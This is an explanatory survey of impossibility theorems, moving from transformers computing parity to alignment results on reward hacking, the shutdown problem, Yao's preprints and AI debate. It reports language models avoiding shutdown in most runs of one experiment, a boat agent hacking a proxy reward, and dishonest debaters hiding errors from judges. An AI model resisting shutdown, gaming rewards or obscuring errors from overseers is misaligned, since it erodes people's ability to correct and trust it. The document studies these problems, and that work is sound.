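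| Yang and colleagues, 2025 | 2 | Hard attention, and layer normalisation with ε = 0 |
| Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026 | 4 | None of these |

(Hahn's theorem covers only hard attention that selects a single position. The hard attention in the 2025 construction by Yang and colleagues averages over tied positions.)

The four-layer transformer does not count the 1s in the ordinary sense. If a string has k 1s, it arranges for the last position to attend to position k, whose encoding records whether k is even. Suppose first that k is at least 1 and at most a small fraction of n. Three layers are then enough:

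- The first layer gives each 1 a weight of 1 and each 0 a tiny weight of α/n, where α is a small constant. From the resulting average it calculates the number γ = 10/(1 + α(1/k − 1/n)), which is different for every k.
- The second layer gives position i a weight of i^γ and takes the average of i^10. This magnifies the differences between values of γ enormously.
- The third layer uses the result to calculate scores that are highest at position k, where the lead over every other position is at least proportional to n^6. Nearly all the weight then goes to position k, and the output is close to +1 if k is even and −1 if k is odd.

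With n = 100 and α = 0.1, for example, γ is 9.960 for a string with 20 1s and 9.963 for one with 21. After the second layer, the gap is more than 10^15. The remaining layer handles strings that have no 1s or too many. It splits the string into an even number of sparser strings and adds a single 1 to each, which leaves the overall parity unchanged. The later layers process these strings in parallel, and the last feed-forward network combines their parities.

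This is a better construction than the earlier ones because it uses soft attention, has no layer normalisation, and works whether or not a position can read the symbols after it. But the result concerns expressivity, and the paper gives no reason to think training would discover this method, which looks nothing like a solution gradient descent would build up in small steps.

### A random transformer almost never computes parity

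The other paper, *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* by Blanka Kövér and colleagues, claims that transformers cannot learn parity or FIRST on very long inputs. The argument depends on strings with sensitivity 0, of which majority has exponentially many and parity and FIRST have none.

Kövér and colleagues consider a transformer with L layers, lists of D numbers, ε equal to zero, and randomly drawn parameters. They prove that, with probability 1, at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) strings of length N have sensitivity 0, for all sufficiently large N. A function with fewer such strings at every large N can therefore come only from a set of parameter settings that has measure zero. The diagonal of a square, for example, has measure zero within the square. It contains infinitely many points but has no area, so a randomly chosen point in the square has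 probability zero of being on it.

The proof works by showing that layer normalisation rarely magnifies much. Each layer adds a random list of D numbers, called a bias, just before normalising. The magnification is large only if all D numbers in the resulting list are nearly equal. If each number after the first had a one in ten chance of being close enough, a list of 128 would meet this condition with probability 10^−127. Kövér and colleagues bound this probability for every position and layer, then add up the probabilities of failure over all lengths. The total is finite, so with probability 1 the conclusion fails at only finitely many lengths.

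A random transformer is unusual in this respect. If someone chose the answer for each string by tossing a coin, there would be only about a 63% chance that the resulting function had at least one string of sensitivity 0.

The length N that counts as "sufficiently large" can be quite large. For a network with 12 layers and lists of 768 numbers, the formula gives a guarantee of about N^27 strings. There are only 2^N strings of length N, which is fewer than N^27 until N reaches about 208. So the guarantee cannot hold for 100-bit strings in a network of this size.

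### Does missing the target at the start mean that training misses it?

Kövér and colleagues prove that random parameters do not compute parity or FIRST for long enough inputs, and they call both functions "provably unlearnable" for such inputs. Random parameters almost never do what people want, which is why models are trained, so concluding that the functions are unlearnable requires a further step.

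That inference does not hold in general. With the loss of 5w² and the step size of 0.03 from the earlier example, each step of gradient descent multiplies w, the distance from the correct value, by 0.7. If w starts at a random value, it has probability zero of starting at exactly 0, and it never reaches exactly 0 later. But after 50 steps it is about 50 million times smaller than at the start, so for nearly every purpose training has succeeded.

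Kövér and colleagues support the step with an analogy to Bayesian learning, in which a learner starts with a probability distribution over parameter settings and updates it on the data. A set that starts with probability zero stays at zero. They acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian. Even if it were, the argument would show only that the learner never gives the exact solution a probability above zero. A Bayesian learner that starts with a uniform distribution over w always gives w = 0 a probability of zero, but it can still become almost certain that w is very close to 0.

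Whether being close is enough depends on the length of the strings. Kövér and colleagues count an answer only if the output is at least ξ or at most −ξ, where ξ is a fixed margin. Suppose a transformer clears this margin with room to spare on every string of 100 bits. Small changes to the parameters normally change the output only slightly, so nearby settings also succeed at 100 bits, and together they have positive volume. Random initialisation could land in that region, and training could enter it. The region for 1,000 bits may be much smaller. Only the set of settings that work at every length, or at every length beyond some point, has measure zero.

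Hahn and Rofin's theorem implies that even a slight deviation from an exact parity solution leads to failure on long enough strings, so a model that must handle strings of every length needs an exact solution. The measure-zero theorem does not determine whether a model can handle parity on strings of at most 100 bits.

The experiments in the paper support this reading. Kövér and colleagues examined randomly initialised transformers with 2 to 6 layers on strings of 100 bits. They tried four methods of initialisation, and with each, the vast majority of strings had sensitivity 0 or close to it. They then trained transformers on 10,000 strings of 100 bits. Every network trained on majority or FIRST learned its task perfectly. The networks trained on parity had higher sensitivity on some strings, but none reached the correct profile, in which every string has sensitivity 100.

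The theorem's conclusion is the same for FIRST and parity, but training at 100 bits succeeded on FIRST and failed on parity. So the absence of zero-sensitivity strings cannot fully explain why parity is hard in practice. Average sensitivity fits these results better, since it is 1 for FIRST and 100 for parity. Kövér and colleagues acknowledge that their results are asymptotic and may apply only to inputs longer than those used in practice. They also conjecture that the settings that compute majority have positive measure, but nobody has proved this.

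Still, impossibility theorems can also address whether training will find a setting that has been proved to exist. For parity, this question remained open after Chiang and Cholak's 2022 existence proof. Hahn and Rofin answered part of it with a theorem about every transformer that computes parity, and Kövér and colleagues answered another part with a theorem about almost every parameter setting. A proof that training fails would still have to follow the parameters from their random start through gradient descent.

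### Why the two 2026 papers are consistent

Kövér and colleagues also consider layer normalisation with ε greater than zero, which is how engineers use it. They prove that, for every parameter setting and not just almost every one, the transformer then fails on every non-constant function once the strings are long enough. The number of functions that such transformers can recognise is also below a fixed limit at any length N, whereas the number of possible functions is 2 to the power 2^N.

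The proof is short. Because ε limits the magnification, flipping one bit of a string of length N changes the output by at most some constant divided by N. The answer changes only if the output moves from ξ or more to −ξ or less, a change of at least 2ξ. If the constant is 50 and ξ is 0.1, flipping one bit cannot change the answer for strings longer than 250 bits.

The four-layer transformer appears to refute this, since it computes parity at every length without relying on ε = 0. There are three differences between the papers:

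| | Kövér and colleagues, ε > 0 | Four-layer construction |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | In every layer | None |
| What counts as an answer | Output beyond a fixed margin | Most probable symbol |
| Positional encodings | Bounded | Grow as a power of the position |

The different definitions of an answer do not explain the conflict. Choosing the most probable symbol is the easier standard, since a tiny lead is enough, but the four-layer transformer's lead does not shrink as the string gets longer. It would pass a fixed-margin test too. (The definition does explain why Chiang and Cholak's transformer is consistent with the theorem. Its encoding i/n is never greater than 1, and with ε above zero its answers stay correct while its confidence disappears.)

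The essential difference is that the four-layer transformer's encodings grow. It needs scores whose lead grows at least like n^6, and it gets them from encodings that include numbers of about i^10. Layer normalisation would interfere with this by shrinking large numbers to a fixed scale. But removing layer normalisation does not explain the difference on its own either, because transformers without it are subject to the same 1/n limit if their parameters and encodings are bounded.

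Kövér and colleagues' definition of a transformer places no limit on the positional encodings, but their proofs treat the initial lists as bounded. In the Coleman-Mandula theorem, too, the restriction that mattered was not on the list of conditions. Treating the lists as bounded is reasonable for most practical purposes. Their experiments use the common sine and cosine encoding, which stays between −1 and 1, whereas i^10, where i is the position, reaches 10^20 at position 100.

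The measure-zero theorem would be compatible with the four-layer transformer even if both were about the same class. A set of measure zero can have members, so some setting can succeed even if almost every setting fails.

The paper's experiments used a small positive ε, so the trained networks belong to the class that fails on every non-constant function once strings are long enough. Yet they learned majority and FIRST perfectly on 100-bit strings. A theorem about all lengths can be correct and still have no visible effect on a network that only receives short strings.

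### Writing down the running parity

Parity also becomes easier if the transformer writes out intermediate steps, as in chain of thought. After each bit, it writes 0 if the number of 1s so far is even and 1 if it is odd. For 10110 it writes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the last symbol is the answer.

Each new symbol depends only on the previous running parity and the next bit of the string, so each step has sensitivity 2 however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin prove that the sensitivity of each step is bounded for any task that needs only a fixed number of memory states. When they trained a transformer on parity in this way, the loss around its solutions remained fairly flat even at about 300 bits.

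This removes the steepness, but strictly speaking the measure-zero theorem still applies. Flipping the next bit of the string always changes the next running parity, so no string has sensitivity 0 at any step. By the same reasoning as before, a transformer with random parameters would fail at a step on long enough inputs. Chain of thought turns parity into a series of tasks like FIRST, which are also unlearnable under the theorem but which transformers learn well at the lengths people have tried.

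Solving parity with a chain of thought takes extra computation. Amiri and colleagues proved that, with unique hard attention, the chain must grow at least in proportion to the length of the string. Their proof extends Hahn's argument. If the chain were much shorter than the string, fixing a limited number of input bits could determine every symbol of the chain, including the answer, while leaving other bits free. Flipping a free bit would then change the parity but not the answer.

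In training experiments on strings of up to 500 bits, transformers succeeded with the full chain and with only every second or third running parity, but not with a much shorter chain. Writing meaningless dots helped much less, even with far more dots than bits, so the transformer seems to need the content of the steps and not just the extra time. The lower bound does not apply to soft attention. There, the four-layer transformer answers without any intermediate steps, but nobody has shown that training can produce that solution.

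## How have impossibility theorems about alignment been answered?

Unlike parity, alignment (an AI system doing what people want) has no agreed definition, so critics of impossibility theorems about alignment have questioned the definitions as often as the membership premise.

### Rewarding a stand-in for what people want

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training makes those that earn reward more likely. Engineers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they reward a proxy, and the system may then increase the proxy in a way nobody intended. In one racing game, a boat circled to collect bonuses instead of following the track. Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked when a proxy rules out such behavior in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022).

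A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its value J under a reward function is the total reward it earns on average. Two reward functions are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then increases value under one reward function and decreases it under the other. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the reward functions are unhackable, and increasing the proxy value can never reduce the true value.

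In an example adapted from the paper, a household robot's owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy rewards only a clean attic. The robot has three policies.

| Policy | Rooms it cleans | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | attic, bedroom, kitchen | 3 | 1 |
| B | bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 0 |
| C | kitchen | 1 | 0 |

The proxy ties B with C but never puts two policies in the wrong order, so it is unhackable relative to these three. But the robot could also choose between policies at random. If it follows A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time, its true value is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 and its proxy value is 0.1. The proxy ranks this mixture above B, although B has a true value of 2, so the same two reward functions are hackable when random mixtures are allowed.

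Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens very generally. Their theorem covers any set of policies with "volume", meaning a set that contains some policy and every slight variation of its probabilities. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's value is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two such functions rank policies differently, some small variation increases one and reduces the other, and a set with volume contains that variation.

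They proved the opposite for finite sets of policies. For any true reward and any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, some proxy is unhackable, ranks the policies differently from the true reward, and still distinguishes between some of them. The proof gradually changes the true reward towards one that reverses the order of two policies, and stops when they tie. In the example, we can lower B's value from 2 to 1, where it ties with C, but no further.

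There may be few such proxies. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two situations, two actions and four deterministic policies (ones that involve no chance). Reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 possible rankings of these policies. In each of the 12, only one pair of policies can be tied without making all four equal.

### Would a trained system stay in the restricted set?

Skalse and colleagues considered two ways to avoid their impossibility theorem by restricting the policies, and neither works. Keeping only nearly optimal policies, or only those that nearly always take the same action in a given situation, still leaves a set with volume, so the theorem still applies. Fully deterministic policies avoid it because they form a finite set, but a language model that draws its words at random isn't deterministic.

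Strictly, however, the theorem doesn't cover most neural networks. Each text a language model might have to continue is a different situation, and there are far more such texts than parameters. Varying a billion parameters therefore produces a set of policies that has no volume in the space of all policies. Skalse and colleagues give one example of such a set that allows an unhackable proxy and one that doesn't.

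A simpler argument covers most of this gap. At any setting of the parameters where both the proxy value and the true value have a slope, each has a direction of steepest increase. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change to the parameters increases the proxy value and reduces the true value. For a proxy to be unhackable, the directions would have to coincide at every such setting, which is unlikely when the proxy was written because the true reward was unavailable.

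Technically, the possibility result also applies to neural networks, because computers store parameters with limited precision and the networks of any given design therefore form a finite set. Some unhackable proxy exists for that set, but the proof constructs it from the true reward, and anyone who had the true reward would not need a proxy. The result gives no reason to think that a proxy already in use is unhackable.

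*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restricts the set of policies much further, to a reference policy and the optimal policy for a repaired reward. It proves that the repaired and true rewards are unhackable relative to those two policies. This guarantee is useful if training ends at the optimal policy, but it doesn't cover the policies on the way there, and training may stop at any of them.

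Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order to the true reward, even if training would never encounter them. For example, a reward for washing dishes is hackable if the robot's possible policies include solving climate change, because that policy is valuable but washes no dishes. Nobody expects training to find it. They note that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies for nine settings and found that optimising the proxy led to hacking in five.

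The paper nevertheless concludes that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized", which goes further than the theorem. Its advice to train the policy in a controlled setting and validate it before deployment is better supported, because validation examines the policy that training actually produced.

### When will an agent interfere with its shutdown button?

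In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His theorems are about preferences over trajectories, which are complete sequences of situations and actions, and over lotteries, which assign probabilities to trajectories.

The agent has three options. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent the pressing, or try to cause it. Suppose that it thinks the chance of a press is 50% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent the pressing and 90% if it tries to cause it. Thornley assumes six conditions:

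- The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.
- It doesn't mind when probability shifts between outcomes it is indifferent about.
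- It predicts what it would choose at the next step and takes this into account now.
- It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, only about what else happens.

Under these conditions, an agent that prefers what follows if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing. An agent that prefers what follows a press will reliably try to cause it. For instance, if the agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4, preventing is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, leaving the button alone is worth 7, and causing is worth 4.6. (The theorem itself doesn't need numerical values.)

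An agent with no preference about the button would escape this conclusion, but Thornley's next theorem shows that such agents are hard to get. The theorem assumes completeness, meaning that for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. The slightest improvement to either lottery turns exact indifference into a preference.

Suppose an agent discovers from 0 to 5 facts over a trajectory that is either short or long. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the length is the same. If it is indifferent between a short trajectory with 3 facts and a long one with 2, then it must prefer a short one with 4 facts to that long one. It can therefore be indifferent between a given short trajectory and at most one long one, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long trajectory.

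A third theorem concerns how much the agent will give up to avoid shutdown. Suppose it prefers discovering 5 facts today and 5 tomorrow to discovering 5 today and then shutting down. If it is patient, it may also prefer 4 facts today and 7 tomorrow to 5 on each day. By transitivity, it then prefers 4 and 7 to 5 followed by shutdown, so it would give up a fact today to avoid shutdown tomorrow. More patient agents will sacrifice more, but patience is also part of what makes an agent useful.

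Thornley presents the theorems as a guide to finding solutions, much as Dardashti recommends for physics. For each condition, he asks whether engineers could train a useful agent to violate it and whether doing so would help. He finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes, but chooses to explore completeness.

### The exit through incomplete preferences

An agent with incomplete preferences can have a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference between two options that remains when one is slightly improved. For example, someone who can't choose between careers in law and music usually still can't choose if the law firm adds £100 to the salary.

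Thornley's proposal, POST (preferences only between same-length trajectories), puts a preferential gap between every two trajectories of different lengths. The fact-finding agent would still prefer 5 facts to 4 at the same length, but it would have no preference in any of the 36 mixed pairs. Violating completeness removes the argument that an agent will interfere with the button, but does not by itself show that the agent will leave it alone.

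*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the problem as an "assistance game", in which a machine acts for a human. Each act includes a decision about whether to shut down, and when the human wants a shutdown, blocking it must always be worse than allowing it. According to the title, safety requires incomplete preferences, but Thornley's theorems do not establish this, since an agent could violate one of their other conditions instead.

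John Wentworth and David Lorell objected that agents with such gaps play strictly dominated strategies, meaning that another available strategy would certainly have done better. Suppose a POST agent is heading for a short trajectory with 5 facts. It has no preference between this and a long trajectory with 3 facts, so it may switch. It also has no preference between that long trajectory and a short one with 4 facts, so it may switch again, ending up with 4 facts when it could have had 5 at the same length.

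*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a formal reply written in 2023, denies that incomplete preferences have this consequence. The agent can block the bad trade by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the short trajectory with 5 facts, it would refuse the short one with 4.

But under this rule, the agent now behaves as though it preferred the long trajectory with 3 facts to the short one with 4, so it has a reason to resist if the short one involves pressing the button. As the agent makes choices, its gaps close in practice, which commenters on *What's hard about the shutdown problem* call "trammelling". However, the rule only has this effect when the agent has previously turned down something better than what is now on offer, so how much trammelling matters depends on the choices the agent faces.

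### Training agents to be neutral about length

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried to train both reinforcement-learning agents and language models to satisfy POST. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the experiments with reinforcement-learning agents, which move around a small grid collecting coins. Moving onto a certain square presses a button that makes the game last longer.

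The training method, DReST, gives less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length, so the agent does better by varying it. The researchers measured two properties:

- Neutrality is the entropy of the game's length, which is highest when the agent makes every length equally likely. With two lengths, a 50–50 split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores 0.47.
- Usefulness compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could expect to collect in a game of that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses.

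Agents trained with DReST came close to the maximum on both measures. This reachability result shows that training can produce the behaviour in small grids. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because choosing at random suggests a preferential gap but doesn't prove one, and because a coin-collecting agent has very few ways to interfere with anyone.

Thorstad mainly objects to the lost performance, which he calls a safety tax. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long game offers 10. An agent that picks each length half the time and collects every available coin averages 5.5 coins, whereas an ordinary agent always picks the long game and gets 10. Both have a Usefulness of 1, because the measure doesn't count the coins lost by ending early. If the long game offers 100 coins, the averages are 50.5 and 100.

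Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that Usefulness differs from everyday usefulness. The tax also applies only when the agent can change how long it runs. If people alone decide when to stop the agent, then by this calculation a neutral agent loses nothing. But agents on long projects may be able to influence that decision, and the objection is serious for them.

### What if people ask the agent to stop?

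Thorstad also questions whether Thornley's conditions fit the cases that matter. A dog may prefer eating something to dropping it, yet drop it when asked. Similarly, an agent might generally prefer to stay on but prefer to shut down once people request it. A request is also evidence that continuing would be harmful, so an agent that cares about the harm may change its mind about which outcome is better. And an agent that cares about respecting requests will care whether it has manipulated the button, which violates the last of the six conditions.

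Thornley anticipated part of this reply. He doubts that engineers could become confident that they had trained a general and strong enough aversion to manipulating the button, given how poorly they can predict what AI systems do. Thorstad answers that engineers need this special training only if the agent is otherwise disposed to ignore people's wishes in a catastrophe, and that the claim that agents have this disposition needs a separate argument. They disagree about which conditions trained agents are likely to meet, but neither disputes the theorem.

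Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. According to Thorstad, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When told that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4 resisted in 2% of runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

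So a sentence in the prompt can change how these models respond to shutdown, which supports Thorstad's point about requests. As he notes, though, the task involved no serious harm, so it can't show how a model would behave when more is at stake. It is also only one task, but *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown test, which should make it easier to test others.

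A theorem by Krakovna and Kramár makes a more questionable assumption, that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. They consider an agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or move on to places it never visited in training. If the agent cares enough about the future, swapping the reward for shutting down with the reward for a place it can keep returning to turns any reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. Under the assumption, the agent will probably avoid shutdown if there are many such places.

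Thorstad replies that trained models apply what they have learned to new situations. A model that won't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake merely because it has never encountered one. The equal weights need the same kind of justification as the similar weights in the averaging form of the no-free-lunch theorem.

### Two preprints that claim there is no way out

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims that alignment through machine learning rests on a logical contradiction, and offers five "pillars of impossibility", each supposedly sufficient on its own. The paper calls a policy perfectly safe if it produces no harm on any input, and "ε-robust" safe if, for every input x, it avoids catastrophe on every input within distance ε of x.

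In this second definition, ε has no effect, because the definition already covers every input x, and any input near x is itself one of those inputs. So a policy is ε-robustly safe exactly when it avoids catastrophe on every input.

Yao's geometric theorem states that the robustly safe settings of a ReLU network have measure zero. (A ReLU unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.) A small example contradicts this. Suppose a network takes an input x between 0 and 1 and outputs w × ReLU(vx), and any output above 1 is catastrophic. Every choice of w and v between 0 and 1 is safe on every input, and those choices fill a square of area 1.

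A small change to the parameters can make a safe network unsafe at the edge of the safe region but not in its interior, so the proof sketch is wrong that it always can. With w and v both at 0.5, the output never exceeds 0.25, and changing either parameter by 0.1 leaves it well below 1. The sketch also assumes that the safety margin has a non-zero slope, which is true throughout this square.

Yao's own simulation fits the theorem poorly too. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a probability of harm below 1%. This is a weaker standard than safety on every input, but policies that meet it can be found, though they are uncommon. Training doesn't draw policies at random, but someone who did would need about 270 draws on average to find one, provided they could recognise it.

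Another theorem's conclusion follows directly from its definition of safety. If exactly one of N possible behaviours counts as safe, the safe fraction is 1/N, which is 1 in 16 for yes-or-no functions of two bits. If safety instead means not answering "yes" to one particular input, 8 of the 16 functions are safe, and the fraction remains one half for any number of bits.

The theorem about verification is more plausible. It states that checking perfect safety is coNP-complete, which roughly means that nobody knows a fast method that works in every case, and most experts doubt one exists. Like Rice's theorem, this limits procedures that must handle all policies, so some policies may still be easy to check. Yao extends the result to positive error rates, but only to rates below the smallest possible non-zero error. With 20-bit inputs, that smallest error is one bad input in 1,048,576, so any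 rate below it allows no bad inputs.

Larger tolerances are much easier to check. If a policy fails on at least 1% of inputs, 460 random tests will reveal a failure with 99% probability. For a failure rate of one in a million, reaching the same probability takes about 4.6 million tests, which is often feasible for software. Yao argues that worst-case guarantees are still the right standard, because a capable system with bad aims would search for the rare inputs that random tests miss. This is a reasonable argument for studying the worst case, but it depends on an assumption about the system's aims that none of the theorems establish.

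The paper's introduction calls safety-critical AI a logical impossibility, but its discussion says the results are "not a declaration of impossibility" and lists three ways forward: limiting capability, accepting some risk, or developing systems that are safe by construction.

A second preprint, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025), claims that "no computational escape routes" exist. In this paper, catastrophe means instability. The paper cites adversarial examples, which are inputs with imperceptible changes made to alter a model's output drastically, as the catastrophic behaviour it describes.

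Under this definition, an abrupt change in output is a catastrophe whether or not it causes harm. A fire alarm that switches on at 60 degrees has a catastrophe at that temperature, even though it is working correctly. A system that gives the same dangerous advice in reply to every question has no catastrophes, because its output never changes.

In the main argument, Yao also wrongly infers from the universal approximation theorem that every useful universal approximator must be densely unstable. The theorem implies only that some networks come close to very unstable functions. A trained network computes only one function, and the same family includes perfectly stable networks, such as one that always outputs zero.

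To connect instability with usefulness, Yao argues that adversarial examples prove real tasks to be unstable. But these examples suggest that the model is unstable rather than the task. When an imperceptible change makes a model classify a panda as a gibbon, people still see a panda, so the correct answer hasn't changed.

One of the paper's formulas wrongly gives an upper limit on the share of safe inputs that falls towards zero as a radius δ shrinks. According to the proof sketch, an input is safe if no boundary between the network's linear pieces lies within δ of it, so a smaller δ makes it easier for an input to be safe. For example, if a network takes one number between 0 and 1 as input and has 1,000 boundaries, at least 99.8% of inputs are safe when δ is one millionth. A ReLU network's output also changes slope at a boundary without jumping, so the boundaries aren't catastrophes.

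### A narrower theorem about what alignment leaves possible

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) prove a much more modest result in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. The support of a language model, for a given prompt, is the set of responses to which it gives a non-zero probability. An alignment method preserves support if every response that was possible before is still possible afterwards. According to the paper, common kinds of training on human preferences preserve support, as long as they don't set any probability to exactly zero.

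According to the theorem, if the original model gives harmful responses a positive probability for some prompt, a support-preserving alignment method leaves that probability positive. The proof is that the method multiplies the probability of each harmful response by a positive factor, so the product is still positive.

Language models commonly give every string of text some probability, so they easily satisfy the membership premise. The conclusion is correspondingly weak, because the theorem rules out a harmful share of exactly zero but sets no lower limit above that. Suppose 2% of a model's responses to some prompt are harmful, and alignment multiplies their probability by e^(−10) before rescaling the total to 1. The new share is about one in a million. With e^(−20), it is about one in 24 billion.

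The theorem no longer applies if some probabilities are set to zero. Many systems already do this when they generate text, for example by considering only the 50 most likely next words. However, this removes a harmful response only if one of its words falls outside the 50, and for some prompts the harmful response may be the most likely one.

Dutt and colleagues also argue that filters with limited computation can't reliably remove all the remaining harm. They state that their results "do not claim that alignment is impossible", and they suggest methods that change what a model can represent instead of only making harmful responses less likely.

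## What would it take to use a possibility theorem about alignment?

One influential possibility theorem in alignment concerns debate. People can often judge work that they could not have done themselves, but an AI system may one day give answers that nobody can judge unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two systems to argue about such answers in front of a human judge. Each system states an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner, which makes the debate a zero-sum game.

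The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. In one example, Alice recommends a vacation in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to weigh only the last point the debaters still dispute, not everything about both places.

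### The theorem and its quantifiers

Irving and colleagues did not prove this claim for human judges. They replaced the human with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Their theorem has this form:

- For every yes-or-no problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that, for every question, optimal play in a debate with polynomially many turns produces the right verdict.

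PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, a program can count the primes below a 100-digit number by testing each number in turn. It needs to store only the current number and the running total, but it would not finish within the age of the universe. As far as anyone knows, many problems in PSPACE are far beyond what a polynomial-time judge could solve alone.

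The proof treats quantifiers as turns in a game. By a textbook result, every problem in PSPACE has an equivalent formula of this kind, where q is the question and H is the judge:

there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that ... H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, ...) = 1

Alice chooses the values after "there is" and Bob chooses the values after "for every". If the formula is true, Alice has a good reply to anything Bob does, so she can always win. If it is false, Bob can always win.

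The witness is therefore a winning strategy for whichever player is right. The theorem assumes that both players play optimally. Strictly, only the player who is right has to, because a winning strategy beats every opponent, but nobody knows in advance which player that is, so both must be able to. The theorem also assumes that the players have unlimited computing power, as *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a paper about single-prover protocols, points out.

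In the theorem's statement, the judge comes after "for every problem", so the theorem allows a different judge for each problem, but people running a real debate have to use the judges they have. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity arguments as "analogies only".

### Catching a lie about primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the recursive step by counting primes. In a small version, Alice claims there are 7 primes from 0 to 15, but there are 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split the range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob picks the half they examine next.

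| Range | Alice's claim | Her split | True split | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge checks only this number, and Alice loses. She could have put the error elsewhere, but if a total is false, at least one of its halves must be false. If she had said 6 and split every range correctly, Bob could not have led her to a false claim.

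A range of a billion numbers takes about 30 rounds, and the judge still does only a few additions and one primality test. The players have to do much more, because Bob needs to know the true count for at least one half to pick the false one. For numbers of up to 200 bits, the debate takes 200 rounds, but the fastest counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite needs about 2^100 steps, so no computer could carry out the winning strategy by that method, even though the strategy exists.

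### An error that neither debater can find

In their 2020 post *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described tests with human debaters and judges. They fixed several problems with the rules but could not fix one, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob may know that the conclusion is false, and therefore that one of the steps must be wrong. But the rules require him to challenge a particular step, and a guess has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The judge can't take his word that an error exists, because Bob could then defeat any long, correct argument with the same objection.

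This doesn't contradict the 2018 theorem, because Bob does have a winning strategy. It might be to challenge step 617, but he can't work out which step to challenge. So when players have limited computation, a proof that honesty wins under optimal play gives little reason to expect that training will reward honesty.

### Limiting the honest player's work

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) added two requirements. The honest debater should not need much more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements should stay constant however much computation the problem takes. In a simple protocol of this kind, Alice writes out a computation with a million steps. Bob can find any error by repeating the computation and comparing the two versions. He points to the first step where they differ, and a human checks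 that step.

They prove that such protocols exist in several settings, including one where human judgements are partly random, and they verified the main theorem for that setting with a proof assistant. With such a protocol, people could give feedback on an entire legal contract by reading a fixed number of its sentences, however long the contract is.

The honest debater, however, must be able to write out the computation in steps that humans can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written-out computation can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even if the system has a short version that only another AI could judge. The debaters then have to break the problem into parts and explore only some of them, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

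The same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to deal with this. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true, so he no longer has to choose one to attack. Alice then picks the subclaim where she thinks Bob's probability is most wrong, and they repeat the process on that subclaim. In the example with 1,000 steps, Bob can give each step a probability of 99.9%. Alice can gain from this only if she can tell the true steps from the false one better than he can.

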